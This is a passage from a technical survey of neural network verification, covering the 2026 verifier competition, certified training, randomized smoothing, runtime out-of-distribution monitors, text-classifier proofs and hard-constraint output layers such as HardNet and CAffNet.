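Vibecheck's developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, call their tool "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code from plain-language instructions. They built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck combines most of the known techniques with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". It received no penalty for a wrong answer in the main track, which is a good record, but the contest can miss false proofs. Independently checkable proofs are more attractive when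 no person wrote the code line by line, and Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term requirement for the contest.

The 2025 contest was smaller. Kaulen and colleagues report eight teams, one of which withdrew, and 16 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won that year too, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so its fall to fourth place in 2026 doesn't mean it got worse. Vibecheck overtook it, and NeuralSAT would still have finished third without its penalties for wrong answers.

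### ACAS Xu since 2017

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show the progress most clearly, because verifiers have been tested on the same problems for nine years. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, for a total of 186 instances. In the original experiments, solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

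The 2026 organisers allowed 116 seconds per instance so that all 186 would fit into six hours. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved every instance. On the first 45, PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each, not counting start-up. Faster hardware explains part of this, but nnenum solved 183 instances using 64 ordinary processor cores and no graphics processor, so better algorithms must have contributed a lot.

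A solved instance can show that the network violates a property its designers wanted. In 47 of the 186 cases, the verifier found a counterexample to the property.

The 2026 contest also introduced a specification format that can relate two runs of one network, or two different networks. Tools can use it to check whether a network is monotonic, for example whether a score always moves in the same direction as an input grows. The smaller "extended" track included 50 monotonicity questions about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

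### Size is a poor guide to difficulty

ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 weights. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. It probably succeeded because some of these properties allow only a few pixels to change. Most ReLUs then stay either active or inactive throughout the region, which leaves few for the verifier to split.

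The road-sign networks from the first section have at most 1.8 million weights, yet no tool proved any of their 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and the other nine remain open. These networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1 to save memory and power. A tiny change in the input can therefore flip one of these values, a jump that straight-line bounds approximate poorly.

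Memory is a separate limit because standard bound propagation keeps its tables of weights and bounds on one graphics processor. A network can therefore be too large to analyse even if its property would be easy to prove. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts methods that developers of large models already use to spread training over several processors. These methods make room for larger tables but don't reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check.

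### The cost in accuracy

Certified training makes networks easier to verify but less accurate. For the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used it to train six image classifiers, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the verifier proves that the answer stays right under every permitted change. The first row of the table shows results for the classifier from the first section, where each colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255.

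| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

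CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and ordinary training has long produced classifiers that get more than 95 percent right. The first network loses more than a tenth of that accuracy and still has a proof for only two thirds of the images. At 8/255, still a slight change to the human eye, it is wrong on more than four images in ten before anybody tampers with them. Few users would accept that error rate unless a wrong answer under attack was much worse than one in normal use.

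Because of the timeouts, it isn't clear which of the networks in the first two rows is more robust. If every property that timed out were true, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.61 percent and the normal one's 72.62 percent. If none were, the normal network would lead by almost six points. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time. Kaulen argues that verification time is becoming a bottleneck for this line of research, since better training is of little use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees.

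### How verifiers go wrong

Most verification theory treats a network as a function on real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. The 32-bit format common on graphics processors keeps only about seven digits, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, and subtracting 100 million then gives 0. Doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. A network adds thousands of terms for each internal value, and different machines may add them in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two computers.

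Rounding can cause errors in the verifier, and it also means that even a correct proof about the network in exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses the second problem by treating the network as ordinary C code and reasoning about its rounded arithmetic. The paper tests eight general-purpose software verifiers on a benchmark of 912 examples, which range from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights. The largest of these networks is roughly a thousandth the size of VGG-16.

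Rounding also affects the competition's own judgments. To apply the stricter 2026 rules on counterexamples, the organisers compute each output with one fixed version of a standard program, which Ladner and colleagues acknowledge also rounds. A counterexample very close to the boundary might count as valid in one version but not in the next, so fixing the version makes the verdict reproducible but does not guarantee that it is correct.

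Eight of the 13 tools gave answers that the organisers marked as incorrect:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These numbers include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. A user can catch a bad counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is much more dangerous because the user has no such check.

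Two benchmarks are designed to catch verifiers' errors. One builds networks from random logic puzzles with known answers, using much the same translation as the NP-completeness proof in the previous section. Four tools solved all 100 of its instances, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong and CORA got one wrong. The other is a new edition of SoundnessBench, the set of networks with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 instances but got the remaining one wrong, so it lost first place on that benchmark. Vibecheck solved 53 and made no errors.

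The vision transformer benchmark gives the clearest reason for caution about results on benchmarks with no known answers. The tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while the next best, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT's perfect score is surprising because it came tenth overall and had penalties on other benchmarks. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT may have found something the others missed, but the competition results can't show whether its proofs are sound.

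### Why transformers are harder

Nearly all current language models are transformers, as are some image classifiers. The two transformers in the competition are very small, with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights each. Their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN still proved only 61.5 percent of the properties within 100 seconds each, even though the properties covered changes of only a single colour step.

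The main difficulty is attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. Each position i has a list of numbers vᵢ, called its value, and another list kᵢ, called its key. The current position n also has a query qₙ. The output is a weighted average of the values:

hₙ = Σ vᵢ·exp(qₙ·kᵢ) / Σ exp(qₙ·kᵢ).

The query, the keys and the values all depend on the input, so this expression multiplies uncertain quantities, takes exponentials of the results and then divides. Suppose there are two positions, and each product qₙ·kᵢ is known only to lie between −1 and 1. Each exponential then lies between 0.37 and 2.72. A simple interval method divides the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible denominator, which gives an upper bound on the first weight of 2.72/0.74, or about 3.7. The true maximum is 0.88, and a weight in an average can never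 exceed 1. Real verifiers use tighter bounds, but some slack remains and grows from layer to layer.

Branch and bound also helps less with exponentials than with ReLUs, because an exponential stays curved however finely its range is split, so splitting shrinks the error without removing it. A ReLU needs only one split to become exactly linear on each side.

### Why text is harder still

Researchers can define a sensible region around a photograph by letting each pixel change a little, because the picture still shows the same thing. There is no such natural region around a sentence. "Take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets without food" differ by a few letters but give opposite advice, and two sentences with the same meaning may share no words.

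One option for text is to list permitted edits, such as replacing words with synonyms. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, there are already 5²⁰ possible sentences, or about 95 trillion. A verifier has to enclose them all in a larger region of numbers and prove the property for the whole region, including points that don't correspond to any sentence.

Proving a property for all possible texts is even harder. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that only runs the model and checks its outputs would, in the worst case, have to try a number of texts proportional to this total. A verifier that examines the weights can avoid this by bounding the model's outputs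 for many inputs at once, but those bounds are loose, as described above.

### Attempts on language models in 2026

Several groups use zonotopes, the many-sided shapes from the previous section, to get bounds for language models. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with every β between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the g's are directions. Because several quantities can share the same β, the shape records how they move together. If one quantity equals x and another equals −x, for instance, a single β describes both and the verifier knows that their sum is 0. Intervals would lose this.

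*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to language models. CORA starts with a zonotope around the input and moves it through the layers. It computes the effect of each linear layer exactly. At a nonlinear step, it uses a linear approximation and adds an interval large enough to contain the error. If the final shape doesn't touch the set of forbidden outputs, the property holds. If it does, the result is "unknown", because the overlap may come only from the added intervals.

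*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses related shapes to check whether the full GPT-2 (124 million weights) keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. Working out how all 50,257 output scores depend on the input would take too much computing, so the method builds detailed bounds for only a limited number of them. With a radius of 0.002, it certified 27 of 50 test texts.

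Some of the certificates were wrong. The researchers then raised a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2 and found no wrong results in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the certified share fell to 40 percent. Adjusting the multiplier until the observed errors disappear is a reasonable engineering precaution, but it doesn't make the method strictly sound. The region is also so narrow that it probably contains few if any rewordings of the original text, and the certificate covers one token rather than a whole answer.

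The developers of NeuralSAT are also working on this problem. Their *ZonoGPT* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues cite, is presented in its subtitle as a step "towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as intervals or zonotopes, with rules for moving them through a network.

Agarwal and colleagues propose to translate the transformer into a weighted automaton, which is simpler. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol, with a weight on each move. To score a text, it multiplies the weights along each possible path and adds up the results. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing and checking such automata, so a faithful translation would let them apply those algorithms to language models.

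The first of the translation's two steps shows that a computer can calculate attention in one pass over the text by keeping the logarithm of the total weight and the weighted average of the values so far. For two equally weighted values, 1 and 3, the running average correctly goes from 1 to 2. The printed formula then divides by the total weight again and gets 1. Removing this last division fixes the error. The calculation needs the final query from the start, so it has to begin again for each new position.

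The second step builds a large table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible ending. Each entry is the model's output on the two joined together. If a small number of basic rows can be combined to produce all the others, an automaton with that number of states reproduces the model exactly on those texts. Otherwise, the method keeps the most important patterns and produces an approximation with a bounded error.

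The obstacle is the size of the table. With two symbols and parts of at most two symbols each, it has seven rows and seven columns. With GPT-2's vocabulary and the same limit, it would have about 2.5 billion of each. The construction covers only one-layer transformers, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried it on a real model because the computing resources it needs grow exponentially.

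They also describe a statistical test of whether a model's outputs follow the same distribution as a known automaton. The test needs only samples, so it could work on a model whose weights are secret. But the required number of samples grows almost as fast as the number of possible texts. For texts of two tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, it is already something like 100 million. According to the theorem, the test accepts every difference below a threshold and rejects every difference above it, but no finite sample can reliably do this for differences very close to the threshold. A usable version would have to leave a gap between the differences it accepts and those it rejects.

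### Randomized smoothing

Sampling works much better for certifying robustness. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* how to get robustness guarantees for large image classifiers without analysing their weights. Their method replaces the classifier with a "smoothed" one, which makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer.

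The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network gives the most common class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change as long as the image moves by less than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

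The guarantee holds because moving the image a short distance barely changes the set of noisy copies. The old and new sets overlap so much that no network can classify them very differently. In the worst case, a move of length r lowers the probability of the top class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). At r = 0.64 this is Φ(0), or one half, and the runner-up has also risen to one half. At any shorter distance, the top class must still be ahead. The argument does not depend on the type of network, so it applies to transformers as well as ReLU networks.

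The exact value of p_A is unknown, so the method estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p_A is at least about 0.87 with 99.9 percent confidence. Setting p_B to the remainder gives a radius of roughly 0.55. With 100,000 samples and the same proportion, the radius rises to about 0.63. More samples soon add little. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only 1.9, and doubling it would take around 500 trillion samples.

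The guarantee is probabilistic only in that, for each image, there is a chance, here 0.1 percent, that the samples were misleading and the stated radius is too large. Otherwise, the result holds for every image within the radius, including any chosen by an attacker. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network may still fail on a tiny change. In practice, the smoothed classifier also has to estimate its most common answer from samples each time, which makes it slower and adds a small chance of error or of no clear answer.

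The radius is also measured differently from distances in the competition's properties, as the square root of the sum of squared changes, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of almost 3 colour steps in every value at once. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than half a step in every value, although it allows much larger changes to a few pixels.

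On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71 percent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by first passing each noisy copy through a separate network that removes noise. Exact verifiers had produced no comparable result for classifiers of that size and accuracy. Adding more noise allows a larger radius but hides details the classifier needs, so accuracy falls, as it does with certified training.

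Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, use another sampling method called conformal inference. It measures how far a network's outputs differ from a prediction on a random sample of inputs, then gives a range that should contain the output for another random input with a stated probability. NNV's developers say this method handles large networks and inputs better. But the guarantee only covers inputs drawn at random in the same way as the sample, so the region can still contain rare inputs that fail, and an attacker would look for those.

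## Restricting a network to inputs it can handle

Every guarantee so far holds only for a stated region, or for inputs drawn in a stated way. To use such a guarantee, engineers can check each input before relying on the network's answer. If the input fails the check, the system abstains, meaning it withholds the answer and hands the case to a person, a simpler program or some other fallback.

Abstention only helps if something else can handle the inputs that the network rejects. A doctor can review the few scans that a classifier rejects, but a moving car has to act within a second or so. Its designers therefore need a backup that works without the network.

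### Declared limits

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its developers claim it works, for example dry motorways in daylight. If the system already measures these conditions as numbers, a program can check each one against a lower and an upper limit. The collision-avoidance networks from the first section have only five inputs. A program could check whether those inputs fall within the region covered by the proof and use the network's advice only when they do, so that the proof would cover every accepted input.

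Separate limits on each input can miss unusual combinations. Suppose the training data contains altitudes up to 40,000 feet and speeds up to 500 knots, but no aircraft flying at 500 knots 200 feet above the ground. Such an aircraft would still pass both checks. Many conditions, such as rain in a photograph, can't be limited this way because no single pixel records them. For photographs, the regions where a property has been proved are also far too small to be used to decide which inputs to accept. They contain only images in which every colour value is within a step or two of its value in a known photograph, and new photographs almost never match that closely.

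### Distance and density

Out-of-distribution detection is the general problem of recognising inputs unlike the training data. One approach rejects any input that is too far from the nearest training examples. With sensible units, this would catch the fast, low aircraft. It works poorly on raw pixels, because moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values, while a small obstacle on the road changes only a few. Engineers therefore usually measure the distance between the values that inputs produce in a hidden layer.

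Another approach estimates the density of the training data, meaning how common each kind of input is, and rejects rare inputs. This can fail when each input contains many values. Suppose the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph varied independently, each following a normal distribution. The image with the highest density would be blank, with every value at its average. Typical photographs would be about 55 standard deviations away from it, so a density check would accept an image unlike anything in the training data.

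The simplest check uses the network's own confidence, which can be high even on unfamiliar inputs. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, trained a network on three kinds of clothing and tested it on a fourth. It usually gave the new items near-certain scores for one of the three known kinds, much as it did for familiar items. This is expected because ordinary training never rewards low confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

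### Records of hidden activations

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, look at which ReLUs are active in a layer near the output. After training, they run the training images through the network and store, for each class, the on/off patterns of the images it classifies correctly. When the network is in use, a monitor raises a warning if a new image's pattern isn't among those stored for the predicted class.

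Requiring an exact match is strict, so they also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ places. If the stored pattern is 001 and γ is 1, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. Their data structure can handle only about 200 ReLUs, so in larger layers they monitor only those that most influence the class score. The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes later detectors that avoid this structure and count the differing places instead.

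Henzinger and colleagues instead store, for each class, the lowest and highest value that each watched neuron took in training. In their small example, one class has values from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network assigns a new input to that class, values of 0.03 and 0.35 pass, while 0.2 and 0.35 produce the output "do not know". Together, the ranges form a box, and a single box around a whole class may include large regions with no training examples, so they first group similar examples and draw a box around each group.

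Boxes are quick to check. The range monitor took about 2 seconds to check four layers for 10,000 images of handwritten digits, while the on/off monitor took 17 seconds for one layer. Octagons, a tighter shape that also limits pairs of neurons, took 121 seconds for one layer. They also detected fewer unfamiliar digits and gave more false alarms than boxes over four layers. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes instead of more complicated shapes, partly because boxes need less computation.

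The two kinds of record can give different results on the three-ReLU network from the first section. Suppose an engineer builds both from the eleven tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In these tests, the first ReLU's output ranges from 0 to 0.5. At the dangerous input x = 0.51, its output is 0.01 and the other two output 0, so every value is in range and the range monitor accepts the input. The on/off monitor with γ = 0 raises a warning, because only the first ReLU is on at x = 0.51, while in the tests the ReLUs were either all off or all on. With γ = 1 it accepts this input too, because the pattern differs from "all off" in just one place.

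### False alarms

A monitor that checks many neurons has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it checks 300, and each stays within its recorded range on 99.9 percent of normal inputs. If the neurons were independent, all 300 would stay in range on only 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent, of normal inputs, and the monitor would reject the other 26 percent. Real neurons are not independent, so the false-alarm rate could be as low as 0.1 percent, if they all leave their ranges on the same inputs, or as high as 30 percent, if no two ever leave their ranges on the same input.

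The figure of 99.9 percent is not especially pessimistic. If n training examples set a range, a new value from the same source is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and it falls outside the range only if it comes first or last. The chance of that is 2/(n + 1), or 0.1 percent for 1,999 examples. To reduce the monitor's false alarm rate to 1 percent, still assuming independence, each neuron would have to leave its range on only about one normal input in 30,000, and setting ranges that wide would take roughly 60,000 examples per class. Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 per class for road signs, found this too few, and widened the boxes by 10 percent.

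Wider ranges miss more unfamiliar inputs. If each neuron's values on familiar inputs follow a normal distribution, limits 3.29 standard deviations either side of the average exclude one value in 1,000, and limits of 4.15 exclude one in 30,000. If unfamiliar inputs raise one neuron's average by 4 standard deviations, that neuron goes outside the narrower limits 76 percent of the time but outside the wider ones only 44 percent.

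Cheng and colleagues measured a similar trade-off on handwritten digits. Their network misread 119 of 10,000 validation images. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| γ | Images flagged | Misread images among them | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

Even the most tolerant setting flags 0.6 percent of images. At that rate, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would trigger a warning about every six seconds.

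The trade-off looked better for road signs, where Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop sign. The share of images flagged fell from 32.92 percent at γ = 0 to 4.58 percent at γ = 3. If the sample was 240 images, which fits the published percentages, false alarms fell from 71 to 5 while detected errors fell only from 8 to 6. That is encouraging, but eight errors are too few to conclude much about other signs.

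Developers can tune the tolerance on a separate set of labelled images. For digits, with five known and five unknown classes, Henzinger and colleagues found that widening the boxes by a factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms. They found this value on the test images themselves, so new images would probably still cause some false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) widens the record more systematically by storing every activation pattern that could result from a bounded change to each training example, so no such change can cause a false alarm.

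### When detection is possible

No detector can avoid all errors when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and unfamiliar ones from 0.5 to 1.5. Half of the unfamiliar inputs then lie between 0.5 and 1, where familiar inputs also occur, so a detector that flags every unfamiliar input must also flag half of the familiar ones.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when a detector of unfamiliar inputs can reliably learn to perform almost as well as possible. They derive a condition that a problem must meet for this to happen, and they prove that in some settings no learning method can succeed. A basic difficulty is that the detector must learn without examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which could be almost anything. But they also find that some of the assumptions behind these impossibility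 results may not hold in practice.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of success. Roughly, uniform learnability requires a single number of training examples to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the case. Suppose familiar inputs fill the range from 0 to 1 except for one narrow gap, and unfamiliar inputs come from the gap. If the gap is a thousandth wide, 100 examples can't reveal it, because the spaces between neighbouring examples are about ten times wider, but 100,000 examples make it obvious. Any gap becomes visible with enough examples, but no single number is enough for all gaps, so a developer who doesn't know the gap's width still can't tell whether the training set is large enough.

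### Screening text for a larger model

The safeNLP benchmark from the first section applies regions to text. When one of its two classifiers recognises a medical query or a question about whether the user is talking to a machine, the system could give a fixed, approved reply instead of the chatbot's own. Each proof covers a box around one known sentence and its rewordings. Each classifier has only 128 ReLUs, and Ladner and colleagues allow 20 seconds per box. Judging by the competition totals, α,β-CROWN found a proof or a counterexample for nearly all of the 1,080 verification problems in 2026.

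A proof is only useful if real messages fall inside the boxes. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NLP Verification*, the study behind the benchmark, with 144,500 altered versions of the questions about identity and 11,209 of the medical queries. They compared the boxes with cubes of a fixed size around each original sentence. The table gives the share of altered sentences inside at least one region, and the share of regions that one verifier, ERAN, could prove for an ordinarily trained classifier.

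| Region | Identity: sentences inside | Identity: regions proved | Medical: sentences inside | Medical: regions proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cubes (±0.005) | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Larger cubes (±0.05) | 38.47% | 0.00% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain little except the original sentences. The boxes are a better compromise, and better training and verifiers increase the share that can be verified. When Casadio and colleagues trained the classifiers on the worst points they could find in each box, Marabou verified 45.12 percent of the identity boxes and α,β-CROWN verified 88.41 percent of the medical ones.

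The shares of sentences inside boxes include those in boxes that no verifier proved. If the proved boxes contain a proportional share, only about 22 percent of the altered identity questions and 25 percent of the medical ones have a guarantee. Real users' sentences might fall inside the boxes less often, because most of the altered sentences were known sentences with typing errors or small changes to words.

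The classifier still labels messages outside the boxes, but without a guarantee. In a later experiment, training on the boxes raised the share of altered identity questions the classifier recognised from 71.86 to 94.66 percent, but the classifier also intercepted more harmless messages. So far, the training seems to have improved the classifier more than the proofs have.

A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. A language model asked to reword a question about whether the user was chatting to a human produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence falls inside a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it. Two people checked 50 such rewordings of sentences from the identity collection. One judged that 20 percent no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24 percent didn't. With this filter, the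 mistake usually causes an unnecessary fixed reply. It would be more dangerous if the box were supposed to contain only safe messages.

The proof also does not cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers. In Casadio and colleagues' main experiments, that model has 22 million weights and the classifier has about 4,000.

### Familiar inputs with wrong answers

The network may still misclassify an input that the monitor accepts. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the monitor with γ = 0 accepted 9,234 images, and the network misclassified 37 of them (0.4 percent). With γ = 2, the monitor accepted 9,940 images, and the network misclassified 100 of them (1.0 percent). Without a monitor, the error rate was 1.2 percent.

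Henzinger and colleagues explain that a point outside a box is definitely unlike the examples used to draw it, but a point inside may still belong to another class. They treat wrong answers on familiar kinds of input as a separate problem, called failure prediction. An attacker who knows the recorded ranges can look for a small change to an image that produces a wrong answer while keeping every monitored neuron within its range.

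A verifier can sometimes prove a property of the network's output for every accepted input. An engineer gives it the box of recorded ranges as the input region for the remaining layers. For a steering network, the proof could show that no accepted image produces a command above a stated angle. The same method can't prove that an accepted image the network labels "stop sign" shows a stop sign, because the box contains only activation values and not the true labels of the images that produce them.

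## Building constraints into the output layer

A verifier may find that a network lacks the required property, or it may run out of time. If the property is an output limit, and a program can calculate that limit from the input, engineers can instead add a final layer that corrects every output beyond it. The limit then holds whatever the network's weights are. The first section gave an example of such a correction, which replaced y with the smaller of y and 0.5.

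Standard components handle a few other simple cases. A sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. But many useful constraints link several outputs. For example, the power stations on a grid must together produce what customers use without overloading any line.

### Penalties during training

Developers often use a soft constraint instead, which is a penalty added to the loss whenever an output breaks the limit. Suppose the examples pull an output towards 2 but the limit is 1. Training then minimises

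(y − 2)² + λ·ReLU(y − 1)²,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at y = (2 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 1.5 for λ = 1, 1.1 for λ = 9 and 1.01 for λ = 99. The output gets closer to the limit but never reaches it. A very large λ also makes the penalty dominate everything else the network should learn. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, saw this in a small control problem, where a large weight enforced the limits but gave worse solutions and a small weight failed to enforce them.

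The penalty also acts only at the training examples. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them from −2 to 2, with certain output values forbidden in each part of the range. Averaged over five runs, the worst violation was 3.16 for a plain network, 3.70 for one trained with a penalty, and zero for one with a hard constraint, meaning a layer that makes violations impossible. The hard-constrained network also had a lower mean squared error than the plain network, 0.16 against 1.85, presumably because the constraints carry information about the function where there are no examples.

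### One linear constraint

Suppose the network's raw output is a list of numbers z, and the constraint is a·y ≤ b, where a·y is the weighted sum a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … The layer should return the projection of z, which is the closest point to z that satisfies the constraint. If z already satisfies the constraint, the projection is z itself. Otherwise, the projection is the point where the line through z parallel to a meets the boundary a·y = b, because moving at right angles to a adds distance without changing a·y.

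The corrected output is therefore z − t·a for some number t. Setting a·y equal to b gives t = (a·z − b)/‖a‖², where ‖a‖² is the squared length a₁² + a₂² + … A ReLU covers both cases in one formula:

y = z − a·ReLU(a·z − b)/‖a‖².

If a = (1, 1) and b = 1, the two outputs must sum to at most 1. A raw output of (1, 1) exceeds this limit by 1. Since ‖a‖² = 2, the layer subtracts 0.5 from each output and returns (0.5, 0.5).

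Both a and b can depend on the input x. Min and Azizan give the example of requiring the first output to be at least x times the second. The layer changes the raw output (3, 5) to (4, 4) at x = 1 and to (4.4, 2.2) at x = 2. The training procedure can handle every step in the formula, so the layer can be in place from the start of training and the network can learn to allow for it.

### Several constraints and HardNet

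When there are several constraints, written together as A(x)y ≤ b(x), correcting the outputs to satisfy one can violate another. Suppose the outputs must satisfy y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≥ 0.8. Correcting (1, 1) to satisfy the first constraint gives (0.5, 0.5), which violates the second. Raising y₂ to 0.8 gives (0.5, 0.8), which violates the first again, by 0.3. This violation halves in each further round, and the outputs approach (0.2, 0.8) without reaching it.

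HardNet avoids the repetition by correcting all the constraints in one step. Each row of the table A defines one weighted sum of the outputs, which may have a lower limit, an upper limit or both. If l and u are the lists of limits, the layer returns

y = z + A⁺[ReLU(l − Az) − ReLU(Az − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

The bracket lists how much each weighted sum must change, and A⁺ converts that list into a change in the outputs. Min and Azizan prove that every violated sum moves exactly to its limit while every other sum keeps its value. In the example, y₁ + y₂ must fall from 2 to 1 and y₂ must stay at 1, so the result is (0, 1). This satisfies both constraints but is a little further from the raw output than (0.2, 0.8).

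The formula works only if A has full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. If an engineer adds a third constraint, y₁ ≥ 0.1, the formula would have to reduce y₁ + y₂ from 2 to 1 while keeping y₁ and y₂ both at 1. This is impossible, even though acceptable outputs such as (0.2, 0.8) exist. HardNet can therefore constrain at most as many weighted sums as there are outputs.

A constraint layer might also restrict the network too much. For example, a network that always returned (0, 0.9) would satisfy the first two constraints but be useless. Plain networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough one can approximate any continuous function on a bounded input region as closely as desired. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet keeps this ability for every target function that satisfies the constraints, provided A(x) varies continuously with x. If a plain network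 is already close to such a function, it can violate the constraints only slightly, so the layer changes its output only slightly. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

### More constraints than outputs

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, remove the rank condition by trying many possible corrections. If the raw output breaks a constraint, their layer

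1. lists the subsets of the constraints, up to as many at a time as there are outputs;
2. finds, for each subset, a point where all the constraints in it are exactly at their limits;
3. discards the points that break any other constraint;
4. returns the remaining point that is nearest to the raw output.

The three constraints above give six subsets. Taking one constraint at a time gives (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.8) and (0.1, 1), each of which breaks another constraint. Taking two at a time gives (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.8), all of which are acceptable, and the layer returns the nearest, (0.2, 0.8). Where a subset leaves a line of possible points, a second trained network sets the position along the line.

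Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate remains if any acceptable output exists, and that CAffNet, like HardNet, is still a universal approximator. But m constraints can have up to 2ᵐ − 1 subsets, about a million for m = 20. A "lite" version keeps only the smallest and largest subsets. Zhao and colleagues also note that the output can jump when two candidates are equally near, which could matter for a motor or a steering system.

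### Convex sets and nonlinear equations

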